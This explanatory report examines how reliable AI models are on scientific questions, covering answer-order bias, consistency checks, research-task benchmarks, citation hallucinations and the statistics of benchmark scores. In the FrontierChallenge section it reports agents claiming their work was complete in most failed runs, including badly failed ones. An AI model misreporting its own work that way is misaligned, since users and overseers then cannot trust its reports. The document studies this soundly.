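A model can choose an answer because of its letter or its place in the list. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives the example of a school science question about what type of energy a radiator gives off. The small model Phi-3-mini chose A when A was "heat", the right answer. When the researchers moved "heat" to B, C and D in turn, the model still chose A, which was now electrical, solar or light energy. Anyone who had tested only the original order would have concluded that the model could answer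 the question.

GPQA's source file always lists the correct answer first, so testers have to shuffle the options. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) left the order unchanged for its human participants, who chose the first option 38.2% of the time, compared with 20.9% on other tests with shuffled options. Because the first option was always correct, 38.2% is the participants' accuracy, and it is close to the 34% that skilled non-experts scored when GPQA was new. The paper instead treats the difference between 38.2% and 20.9% as a sign of position bias.

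Ding gave models 48 GPQA questions with the answer options in their original order and in two random orders. GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in all three orders for 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's did for 35%. Both models also chose D only about 15% of the time, regardless of where the right answer was. The order of the options clearly affected many answers from models of this generation when they answered without written reasoning.

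The accuracy figures from the same test are harder to interpret. GPT-4.1 mini fell from 50% to 29% after shuffling, and GPT-4.1 fell from 46% to 39%. A preference for certain letters shouldn't cause such a drop, because the right answer was already equally often at A, B, C and D in the original order, so the preference would lower accuracy about as much before shuffling as after it. Chance may explain part of the drop, since 48 questions is a small sample. The models could also have memorised some of the original answer letters, or the answer key may have contained mistakes after the shuffle.

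Reordering the answer options can also correct errors. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a system that answers questions from scientific literature. It chose D for 22 of 50 questions, although the right answers were spread almost evenly over the four letters. Its developers had it answer each question twice more with the options in different orders, and took the majority answer. This changed four answers and raised accuracy from 84% to 92%, so all four changes must have been corrections. On a separate development set, the method changed two answers, both for the better. These results are encouraging, but six changes are few, and the method triples the number of answers the system has to generate.

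*VeRA* altered the GPQA Diamond questions themselves, which barely changed average scores. With five answers per question, the changes for individual models ranged from a 2.3-point drop for MiniMax M2 to a 3.5-point gain for Kimi K2 Thinking. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 86.7% to 85.7%. Language models validated the reference answers to the altered questions, so some of those answers may be wrong.

A model's average score can stay steady across reworded versions of a test even if it gets different questions right in each. If rewording turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the score stays the same. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* used about seven versions of each of 902 school mathematics questions and measured the share of questions that a model answered reliably across versions. Some models with accuracies within three points of each other differed clearly on this measure.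 A similar test on specialist scientific facts would be more useful here, since rewording a calculation also changes how easy it is to parse, which matters less for a short factual question.

### Disagreement as a sign of error

When a model gives different answers to the same question, at most one of them can be right. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, which showed that it didn't know the date. Users can check for this kind of disagreement without knowing the correct answer.

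The number of errors such a check finds depends on the model and the type of question. In the table, a question from Ding's GPQA results is flagged if fewer than 80% of the sampled answers agree. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages.

| Model | Wrong when at least 80% agree | Wrong when fewer agree | Share of all errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 70% | 58% |
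| GPT-4.1 mini | 36% | 68% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 28% | 62% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 65% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | about 85% | 25% |

Flagged answers were wrong more often than unflagged ones for every model, but the rule missed many errors. It worked worst for the most consistent models. GPT-4.1 reached 80% agreement on 77% of the questions but was wrong on nearly half of those, so the rule flagged only 29% of its errors. Asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step made its agreement a better guide to whether its answers were correct.

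The error rates for high-agreement answers may be overestimates, particularly for Claude Opus 4.7. It answered only 58% of 48 questions correctly, while Vals AI measured the older Claude Opus 4.1 at 76% on the full set. The 48 questions weren't unusually hard, since GPT-4.1 scored about the same on them as on the larger selection. Some answer keys may have been wrong, as Ding notes that a few questions appear to be mislabelled. The Claude test also used only ten samples per question and had no control over temperature.

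Comparing two answers from the same model catches more errors on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones. On SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues' safeguard, which has a model abstain when its two answers differ, removed about 68% of the wrong answers from GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, along with a smaller share of the right ones. It removed only a third of Claude Opus 4.5's wrong answers. That model had already declined about a third of the questions, so its remaining errors may have been mostly ones it would repeat.

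Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree works better on open questions, partly because they have more possible wrong answers. If a model picks at random among m wrong answers, two wrong tries will match with probability 1/m, which is one in three on a GPQA question and one in 364 for a birthday. Ding's results fit this explanation. In all six comparisons, agreement was more closely related to correctness on the competition mathematics questions, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, than on GPQA.

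Other signs of uncertainty did no better than agreement between repeated answers in a test on 50 GPQA questions. Ding compared agreement with two alternatives, GPT-4.1 mini's stated confidence and the probability it gave to its answer being true. On a scale where 0 means no relationship with correctness and 1 a perfect one, agreement scored 0.31, stated confidence 0.21 and the probability 0.19, but the sample was too small to establish which is best. Stopping as soon as a clear consensus emerged cut the number of answers sampled by 60% with no increase in errors.

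Repeating a question will not reveal an error if the model gives the same wrong answer every time. On 28% of the GPQA questions given to GPT-4.1, the model confidently repeated a wrong answer for every participant who ran the question, even though the participants had written their own prompts. Some of these questions may be faulty, but a model that has learned a common misconception would also repeat a wrong answer.

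Checking an answer with a second model helps less than it would if the models made independent mistakes. In Ding's comparison, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 14 of the same questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. About five matches would be expected by chance. Faulty answer keys or similar training data could explain some of the overlap.

Chatbots can share mistakes outside science too. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff reviewed the answers to 22 of the questions and found clearly inconsistent answers in only a handful of cases. But several of the chatbots described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, an error that a user could not have found by comparing their answers.

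## Accuracy in research tasks, long conversations and with web search

Most of the tests described so far use short questions with one right answer, and the model works without tools. Scientists also ask models to analyse data, summarise research with references, or work on a problem over many messages, often with web search switched on. Several recent tests resemble this kind of use more closely.

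### Olympiad problems and open research tasks

FrontierScience, OpenAI's benchmark by Wang and colleagues, has two parts, Olympiad and Research. Former medallists and coaches from international science olympiads wrote the Olympiad problems, which have a number, a formula or a short phrase as their answer. Researchers with a PhD, or working towards one, based the Research tasks on the kind of subproblem that comes up in their own work. Each Research task should take at least three to five hours. The published set has 100 Olympiad problems and 60 Research tasks. Without web browsing, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad part and 25% on the Research part.

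Other models showed a similar gap at launch. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 71% and 18%, and Grok 4 scored 66% and 16%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems*. eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning* attributes GPT-5.2's 52-point drop to an "ambiguity barrier", but part of the drop comes from the marking.

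Olympiad answers are marked right or wrong, while each Research task has its author's ten-point marking scheme, which also covers intermediate steps. One plasma physics task, for example, gives a point for deriving a general equation for a wave and another for simplifying it correctly for a cold plasma. GPT-5 awards the points, and an answer needs seven to pass.

A pass mark turns moderate differences in points into large differences in pass rates. Suppose a task has ten one-point items, the pass mark is seven, and a model has the same independent chance of earning each point. It passes 27% of tasks if that chance is 55%, and 78% if it is 75%. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), the technical report on a model of that name, gives average scores of 6.7 and 6.9 points for two set-ups. The calculation predicts pass rates of 57% and 62%, close to the actual 55% and 63%. By the same calculation, GPT-5.2, which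 passed 25% of tasks, probably earned around half of the available points (about 5.4 out of ten).

Some of the missing points depend on recall. One chemistry task asks how changing certain nitrogen atoms in the ring of phthalocyanines, a family of ring-shaped dyes, affects a nickel compound, and which synthesis makes such changes possible. The marking scheme gives a point for describing a synthesis that uses thiolates (sulphur compounds), and several more for the properties of forms with 16 and 17 electrons in the ring. The question mentions none of these. The sample response printed by Wang and colleagues offers sound general chemistry but speculates about 20 or 22 electrons. A chemist who had never heard of the thiolate route would struggle to deduce it, so this "open-ended reasoning" task partly tests recall of specialist knowledge.

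Scores on the Research tasks have risen since then. *Apodex 1.1* lists 34% for GPT-5.5, 55% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 63% for a team of Apodex agents. These figures come from developers, and the set-ups differ. For example, the Apodex models used tools, and a version with only 35 billion weights scored 45% with them, well above GPT-5.5. There are 60 tasks, so the Apodex team's eight-point lead over DeepSeek is a difference of only five tasks.

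The gap between the two kinds of task remains for some models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 29.45 out of 30 on the theory paper of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, slightly above the best human, according to *ScienceArena* (2026), but its FrontierScience Research score in the Apodex list is 17%. Wang and colleagues tested no people, so we don't know how a specialist would do on the Research tasks. They also discarded or changed questions that OpenAI's own models handled well, which lowers the scores of those models in particular.

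### Finishing a whole analysis

FrontierScience tasks end in a written answer, while *FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives agents fixed data and asks for a complete set of results. In one task, the agent receives 18 microscope images of cells growing back across a gap. It has to measure the gap in every image, calculate how fast the gap closes in each of two groups, test whether the groups differ, and submit the code, two tables, two graphs and a report. The researchers, who work for the developer of Apodex, tested 12 models on 97 such tasks from chemistry, materials science, molecular simulation and biology.

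The best two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, each completed 20 of the 97 tasks (20.6%). GPT-5.6 Sol's average score was much higher, at 87.9 out of 100, because an agent can score well on a task but passes only if it meets essentially every requirement. If a task had 12 independent requirements and an agent met each with a probability of 0.879, it would complete the task 21% of the time. In electrochemistry, which had only six tasks, the best average score was 94.9, but no model completed any.

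Many of these failures are therefore near misses, and a scientist might repair some of them in minutes, but only after noticing them. The agents' own reports are little help in noticing them. Su and colleagues examined 970 runs of Claude Code, Anthropic's program for running agents, with ten different models. They searched the final messages for claims that the work was complete and found them in 641 of the 849 failed runs (75.5%) and in 90.1% of the successful ones.

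From these figures, about 750 runs ended with a claim of completion, but only about 109 of them (15%) had passed. The pass rate for all 970 runs was 12.5%, so a run that ended with this claim was barely more likely to have passed. Not all of the other 641 or so claims were seriously wrong, because an agent that missed one label on a graph could reasonably think it had finished. But 61% of the runs that scored below 50 out of 100 also ended with a claim of completion, and those claims were more clearly wrong.

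Each model attempted each task only once. The developer's interest in the outcome is less of a concern because its own model completed just 12% of the tasks at best. However, GPT-5.6 Sol judged some of the criteria for all the models, including itself.

*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 56 research tasks that 42 physicists made from their own projects. Each task comes with a short brief like one a supervisor might give. The agent has to read the literature, choose a method, produce numerical results and write a paper. Test scripts check the numbers, and a grading model checks the paper against the physicist's list of essential requirements. A run has to pass both checks. Each of 22 models tried every task three times, and the highest pass rate was 27% (46 of 168 runs). When Claude Opus 5.5 was used as a substitute grader, it graded other Claude models more leniently,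 so the choice of grader can affect rankings.

Physicists then read all 168 of GPT-6 Astra's runs to find out why it failed. They mainly blamed reasoning that wasn't rigorous enough and a lack of expert intuition, rather than missing physics knowledge or mistakes in carrying out the plan. This is the opposite of what its scores on GPQA Diamond and AA-Omniscience might suggest. An agent that can look up a constant or an equation has less need to remember it, which makes other weaknesses more visible. But "expert intuition" also includes knowledge that rarely appears in papers, such as which approximation tends to fail in a certain regime, so reasoning and knowledge are no easier to separate here than they were for exam questions.

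### Checking claims against their sources

Unlike these studies, *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) counts false statements one by one, in conversations where the model has to cite its sources. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on research papers, medical guidelines and law, and 200 on programming. Half of the questions on research papers come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three answers.

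Except in programming, the checking takes four steps:

1. A model extracts individual claims from each answer, together with the source cited for each.
2. It searches the web for the source and can download the full text, including PDFs.
3. It selects the passages most relevant to the claim.
4. It decides whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the claim.

A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model cites the SimpleQA paper, with the right authors and year, to support the claim that the benchmark's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The paper is real, but it says that the answers should not change over time.

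The table gives the rates for some of the models, all from 2025. For programming, where answers rarely cite sources, the figure is the share of whole responses that contain an invented package, function or installation command.

| Model | Research papers | Medical guidelines | Law | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with thinking | 87.3% | 83.8% | 46.9% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.1% | 85.9% | 46.0% | 31.7% |
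| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 85.6% | 44.8% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 29.6% | 29.2% | 33.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 75.3% | 74.0% | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking and search | 52.6% | 48.8% | 35.6% | 15.8% |

HalluHard measures whether a reader can trust a model's citations, so a rate of 75% does not mean that three quarters of the model's statements about science were false. The checker fails any claim that its source only partly supports and any reference with even one wrong detail. It also fails a true statement about a drug if the model attributes it to a guideline that doesn't contain it. Trustworthy citations are usually a stricter standard than factual accuracy, although a model can pass with a false statement if it accurately reports a source that is wrong. Without search, the model has to recall both the finding and the paper it came from.

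The automatic checker makes mistakes too. Two postgraduate students annotated about 120 claims from research answers, and the checker's verdicts matched their joint verdicts on 97% of the references but only 88% of the contents. If every disagreement were a false alarm, GPT-5.2's rate would fall from 75% to about 63%, which is still high for text with a reference after every factual sentence.

Thinking before answering helped some models, much as it did on short factual questions. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46% without thinking to 29% at low effort, 34% at medium and 26% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 45% and 46% at all three effort levels.

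In a separate test, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about items that were either real but obscure or invented. For example, they asked who wrote a paper that had fewer than 50 citations or one that didn't exist. The models tended to abstain on the invented items and guess on the obscure ones. This fits the microbiology test, where GPT-5 rejected nearly all of the invented species names. Scientists mostly ask about things that exist, so they will get guesses more often than abstentions.

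### Errors in long conversations

On research, medical and legal questions, the share of unsupported claims grew as conversations went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes. An invented reference in the first answer stays in the conversation, and by the third answer it can look like an established one.

To test this explanation, they counted how many of the wrong references in the first answers to research questions appeared again later. For GPT-5.2, 34 of 166 (20%) reappeared without thinking and 19 of 152 (12.5%) with thinking. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 10 of 256 (4%) did, so repetition can't account for much of the rise in Claude's case. An early error could still do harm in other ways, for example if the model accepts a false finding and explains its implications without citing it again.

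The follow-up questions may be another cause. At least in the legal conversations, the simulated user was instructed to ask a specific, focused question that builds on the discussion, so later questions probably need more obscure details than the first. In programming conversations, by contrast, the error rate fell over time. These usually began with a request to build something and narrowed to fixing one function, which left the model fewer opportunities to invent a function.

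An experiment could separate the two causes by replacing the model's first answer with a corrected version and asking the same follow-up question. If the error rate did not fall, the questions would be responsible. A user who finds a mistake can also remove it from the text the model works from by starting a new conversation.

### What web search corrects

Web search eliminates most errors on short factual questions. GPT-5 with thinking and web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, according to an OpenAI figure cited by Fan and colleagues. Without search, GPT-5's accuracy was below 50% in the experiments described earlier. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers may be wrong, so 95% is close to the maximum. However, SimpleQA is well suited to search because each answer is a single fact stated on a web page.

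Search improves longer answers with citations less, and the improvement depends on the model. On research questions, search cut the share of claims with a wrong reference or one that doesn't support them from 84% to 30% for Claude Opus 4.5, but only from 75% to 53% for GPT-5.2. Separating the two errors shows why. Fan and colleagues report the share of claims with a wrong reference, and subtracting it from the total gives the share whose reference is correct but doesn't support the claim.

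| Model, research questions | Wrong reference | Correct reference, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 28% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking and search | 6% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7% | 23% |

Web search removed most of the wrong references for both models, but for GPT-5.2 it hardly changed the share of claims that misreport a real paper. Search results can confirm that a paper exists and who wrote it, but checking a detail from its methods section requires the full text. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from the links they found.

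Claude's larger improvement may be partly due to the sources it cited. It cited encyclopedias and similar pages much more often than GPT-5.2, which more often cited research papers. Encyclopedia pages are easier to open and to summarise correctly. A scientist might still prefer the research paper, but would then have to check whether it contains what the model attributes to it.

In two cases, search didn't lower the error rate. GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions was 33.5% without search and 35.6% with it, and Claude Opus 4.5's rate in programming was 25.7% without search and 29.0% with it. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, so search probably made little difference in these cases. In programming, search halved GPT-5.2's error rate.

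When a model has used search, a correct reference is a better sign that the source supports the claim, but it is no guarantee. Without search, the source failed to support about 66% of GPT-5.2's claims that had a correct reference; with search, the share was 49%. For Claude Opus 4.5, it fell from about 74% to 24%. The remaining errors are harder to spot. Without search, a reader could catch 28 of every 75 faulty claims by GPT-5.2 just by checking whether the reference was correct. With search, the same check catches only 6 of every 53, and finding the others requires reading the source.

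### Scientists' own use

All of these studies use tasks assembled for testing, so none of them measures the error rate on questions that scientists actually ask. The real rate could be lower. Half of HalluHard's research questions come from little-cited papers, FrontierScience excludes tasks that models found easy, and an agent in *FrontierChallenge* has no colleague to correct it halfway through. Scientists can also use models mainly where they can recognise a wrong answer.

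How many errors scientists miss depends on how much they check. The two students who annotated Fan and colleagues' research answers needed about ten hours for ten answers because they first had to understand the cited papers. Few users will take that long to check. To measure how many errors are missed, a field study would have to collect real conversations, have specialists check the claims, and record which wrong claims the scientists went on to use.

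## What a science score says about reliability

Until someone runs such a field study, a scientist has to estimate a model's error rate from its benchmark scores. That estimate is less precise when the test has fewer questions, and it applies less well to work that differs from the questions tested.

### How precise a score is

A different set of 198 questions, written and selected in the same way as GPQA Diamond, would have given GPT-6 Astra a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, estimates the typical size of that difference, the standard error, by treating a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger set. If a model answers a share s of n questions correctly, its standard error is

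√(s(1 − s) / n)

A score of 96.3% on 198 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. Statisticians usually report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated tests. The textbook method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which gives a range of 93.7% to 98.9%.

That method works badly on small tests, especially near 100%. A model that got all 198 questions right would have a standard error of zero, as if its true accuracy were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small tests with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, is 92.7% to 98.2% for GPT-6 Astra and would be 98.1% to 100% for a perfect score.

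Small gaps between the leading models therefore mean little. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3%, one point behind GPT-6 Astra, a difference of two questions. Since both models answered the same questions, comparing them question by question removes some of the chance variation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models this way and found that, as a rule of thumb for most tests, the standard error of the gap between two models is about as large as that of a single score. By that rule, the one-point gap here has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so it is almost no evidence that one model is better. A test would need about 1,400 questions for a one-point gap at this level to be statistically significant.

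GPT-6 Astra is also listed at a higher effort setting, with 96.1%. That is below its best score by less than half a question, so Artificial Analysis must have averaged several runs. Averaging reduces the noise from a model's varying answers but not the noise from the choice of questions, so the true standard error is probably a little under 1.3 points.

AA-Omniscience is much larger. A score of 67% on 6,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.6 points, but two complications make that figure too low:

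- The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Questions that an agent writes from the same reference work may also be easy or hard together.
- A language model marks the answers. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ignoring variation from the choice of grader and its prompt made standard errors 53% to 70% too small. That was for judgements about safety and ideology, and matching a short answer to a key leaves less room for disagreement.

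Neither is large enough to matter for a gap of 26 points. The more serious limitation is that a standard error covers only the chance variation from drawing one set of questions rather than another of the same kind. It doesn't account for faulty answer keys or for users who ask different kinds of questions.

### How the mix of questions changes the result

Suppose a model is right on 96% of one kind of question and 67% of another, and 70% of a user's questions are of the second kind. The model's accuracy for that user is

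0.3 × 96% + 0.7 × 67% ≈ 76%

These illustrative rates are the best September scores on GPQA Diamond and AA-Omniscience, which came from two different models. A scientist's own factual questions could be much easier or harder than those in AA-Omniscience. In this example, raising the model's score on the first kind of question from 96% to 100% would add only 1.2 points to the user's total, because 23 of the about 24 questions in every hundred that the model fails to answer correctly are of the second kind.

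The mix of questions can also change which model is better. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on GPQA Diamond and about 62% on AA-Omniscience, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 93.4% and 67%. If a user's questions resembled those in the two tests, GPT-6 Astra would do better if fewer than about 37% of them were factual, and Fable 5.1 would do better above that. The crossover point is uncertain because the three-point gap on GPQA could be partly chance.

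### The case for trusting a single benchmark

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so a science score carries some information about every other kind of question. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 12 benchmarks from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, including GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and AA-Omniscience. Across the 96 model configurations with scores on all 12, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated. The average rank correlation was 0.79, where 1 means two tests put the models in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 in its own collection of benchmarks. The figure was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for tests in different categories.

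Factor analysis, a method from intelligence research, looks for a few hidden variables that could explain why scores rise and fall together. Zhu set a rule in advance for how many to keep, and under that rule only one was kept. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) also found a single general factor across 156 models and 10 benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. In a related analysis, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one dimension captured about half of the variation in scores, and GPQA Diamond had the largest weight in that dimension. For someone who could see only one score per model, GPQA Diamond would have been a good choice, at least until the top models saturated it.

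The general factor also helps predict how models do on professional and multi-step work. Zhu estimated models' scores on four tests of such work from their average on the other benchmarks, and the estimates accounted for 77% of the differences between models.

Factual knowledge has improved along with other abilities, as rising scores on AA-Omniscience show. A user who replaces a model that scores 70% on GPQA Diamond with one that scores 95% will very probably get better factual recall too.

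### What the general factor consists of

The correlations would look the same whether models have one underlying ability or many separate ones that developers improve at the same time. Epoch AI calls the first explanation "deep" and the second "contingent". If the deep explanation is right, better scientific reasoning should bring better performance on everything else. Under the contingent explanation, each skill improves only because developers work on it, so any skill they neglect could stay weak.

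Epoch AI found a second-largest dimension after the general one, but it was only borderline significant. It separated Anthropic's Claude models, which were strong at acting as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, from several OpenAI models.

Some of the general factor reflects bigger or newer models. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the dominant factor in an earlier collection of results was largely a stand-in for model size. Developers rarely publish the size of frontier models, so Zhu used release dates, which accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Removing the date trend lowered that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with only 96 configurations, the uncertainty range included no drop.

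Zhu also tried extracting three factors from the date-adjusted scores. GPQA Diamond then fell almost entirely under one factor and AA-Omniscience mostly under another. This is weak evidence that the two tests measure different abilities, since Zhu's own rule supported only one factor. The groupings are also odd. IFBench, a test of following instructions, was grouped with GPQA, while AA-Omniscience was grouped with tests of work in a computer terminal. The analysis used the AA-Omniscience Index, which penalises wrong answers, so a difference in guessing could produce the split as easily as a difference in knowledge.

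The limit is clearer in correlations between science tests. Li and colleagues found that GPQA scores closely track scores on SuperGPQA, which is also multiple-choice, but correlate much less with scores on SciRIFF and SciEval, which include free-form and fill-in-the-blank questions. The answer format may be one reason, but the tests also differ in content, and a test on which most models score about the same will correlate weakly with any other.

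Individual models can also depart from the general pattern. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored within a point of each other on GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, but Gemini was more than ten points ahead on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems.

Haznitrama and colleagues isolated the effect of format by giving models the same 200 abstract pattern puzzles with eight answer options and with none. Without the options, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 56.0% to 38.5% and Grok 4 Fast fell from 69.0% to 55.5%, while GPT-5 rose from 54.0% to 60.5%. The change of format alone moved GPT-5 from last of the three to first, although the puzzles involve no scientific facts and GPT-5 was the only one of the three running with reasoning on.

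### Why a correlation does not give an error rate

A correlation between two tests measures how similarly they compare models, not how often any model is right. If every model scored exactly 30 points lower on one test than on the other, the two tests would be perfectly correlated. For a real example of a gap, OpenAI reported 77.3% for o1 on GPQA Diamond, but a later version of o1 scored 60.2% on SuperGPQA, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *SuperGPQA* page. SuperGPQA averages nearly ten options per question, which makes a correct guess less likely, but correcting both scores for guessing still leaves a gap of about 14 points.

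A strong correlation across all models can also be weak among the few that a user is choosing between. Epoch AI warns that tests covering a wide range of release dates will tend to agree, because almost any test ranks a 2019 model below a 2025 one. Suppose two tests have a correlation of r across all models, and the leading models' scores on the first test are spread only u times as widely as those of the whole group. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter around it, the correlation among the leaders is

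ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.79 and u = 0.25, this is about 0.31. A user comparing this month's best models would learn little about their ranking on one test from their ranking on the other.

Researchers can turn a general score into an expected accuracy only for tests that other models have already taken. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index and uses other models' results on each benchmark to fit a curve that gives the expected score at each level of the index. Zhu's predictions also depended on other models' scores on the target test, and they still missed by about half a standard deviation, which is about 7 points if scores typically vary by 15 points around the average. For a new kind of question, such as those that come up in one laboratory, there are no earlier results to fit a curve to.

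The average can also understate the ability of a highly specialised model. Epoch AI notes that such a model may have a low index despite being very capable in its own field.

### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim to

A test has construct validity if its scores reflect the ability people take them to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. Kearns argues that AI researchers often report a benchmark result as if it were the ability itself, without checking the benchmark's construct validity.

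Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how well benchmark developers support such claims. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and narrowed them down to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. A team of 29 experts then answered a standard set of questions about each paper. They found that:

- 78.2% defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, though nearly half of those definitions were contested
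- 53.4% gave some evidence that the benchmark measured it
- 32.4% compared models with people
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results
- fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks

The percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The reviewers also accepted weak evidence of validity, which could include the developers' argument that their design better captured what users want.

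The sample ends in 2024 and doesn't include GPQA, which appeared at a different conference, or the later Humanity's Last Exam and AA-Omniscience. GPQA meets some of these criteria better than most benchmarks, since its developers tested both experts and skilled outsiders. Its weakness is that it tests knowledge and reasoning together. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such component skills separately, so that a low score caused by a lack of knowledge isn't mistaken for poor reasoning. Their advice applies to high scores too.

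A score's validity depends on the claim it is used to support. A GPQA Diamond score of 96.3% is good evidence that a model can answer difficult multiple-choice questions in three sciences. It is weaker evidence that the model reasons well, because some of the questions depend mostly on recall. It is even weaker evidence that what the model tells a scientist is true, because the test has no references to check and a model gets no credit for saying it doesn't know.

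### What better reporting would add, and what it would cost

Publishing a confidence interval and the number of questions takes little work and would stop many readers from treating a one-point lead as real. Users would learn more from other changes, but those take more work.

**Scores by question type** let users weight the results to match the questions they ask. This matters because models have different strengths. In the first AA-Omniscience results, the leading models in the six domains came from three different laboratories, as Jackson and colleagues report. Scores for each type are less precise, however, because they rest on fewer questions. A score of 90% on GPQA Diamond's 19 biology questions has a standard error of about 7 points. Even SuperGPQA, with 26,529 questions, averages only about 93 for each of its 285 disciplines. Developers can also release the result for every question,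 as Stanford AIMS Lab does for 49 models on SuperGPQA, so that anyone can regroup the questions. Sorting them into recall and reasoning still takes judgement.

Penalizing wrong answers shows how much a model guesses, and takes almost no extra work if the grader already separates errors from abstentions. Rankings depend on the size of the penalty, so testers should also publish the counts of right and wrong answers separately. Users can then set a penalty that matches the harm an error would do them. On the current AA-Omniscience questions, Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher than Gemini 4 Carbon if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.53 points, and lower if it is more.

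**Accuracy at a chosen abstention rate** would separate what a model knows from how willing it is to guess. Leaving partial answers aside, Carbon attempts about 64 of every 100 questions and gets 92% of those right, while Fable 5.1 attempts 90 and gets 76% right. For a fair comparison, Fable 5.1 would drop the 26 answers it is least sure of. If those included all of its errors, its accuracy on the remaining 64 would be 100%. If its confidence were unrelated to correctness, its accuracy would stay at 76%. The published results aren't enough to determine where in that range it would fall. Testers would need a confidence score for every answer, and getting one by asking each question repeatedly multiplies the cost of the test.

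Measuring pass^k requires repeated runs, which also make comparisons more precise. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, averaging four answers per question halves the variance of a score, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. The benefit is often greater when comparing two models. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, Wang found that averaging repeated answers cut the smallest statistically significant gap between two models from about 8 points to between 2 and 4. However, four runs take four times as much compute as one, and an error bar based only on the spread between runs omits the variation that comes from which questions are in the test.

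Setting the temperature to zero does not replace repeated runs. In another of Miller's examples, which uses true-or-false questions, a temperature of zero turns a 60% chance of a correct answer into certain success and a 40% chance into certain failure. Repeated runs then give the same answers, but the variance from the choice of questions triples.

Private questions are harder to leak into training data. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of private material in its Intelligence Index to 40%, counting AA-Omniscience and the solutions to CritPt. But private questions are also harder to audit. Outside researchers found the faulty answers in Humanity's Last Exam because they could read the questions, and nobody has published a comparable audit of AA-Omniscience. Letting a few independent specialists check the questions in confidence would preserve most of the protection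 against leaks, though the testers would have to pay them.

Of these practices, only **expert checks in the user's own field** directly measure accuracy on the questions the user asks. A research group could collect questions from its past work, have a model answer them, and then mark the answers itself. If the model got 45 of 50 right, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy would run from 79% to 96%. With 180 of 200 right, it would run from 85% to 93%. Even 50 correct answers out of 50 would leave an error rate of up to 7% plausible.

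Marking takes the most time. Short factual answers are quick to check, but at the pace of Fan and colleagues' annotators, 50 research answers with citations would take more than a working week. The measured accuracy may also be too high, because questions whose answers a group already knows are probably better documented than the ones it would ask a model. Including some questions that the group had to settle by experiment or a long search would reduce this bias. If the group keeps its questions private, it can reuse them to test each new model.
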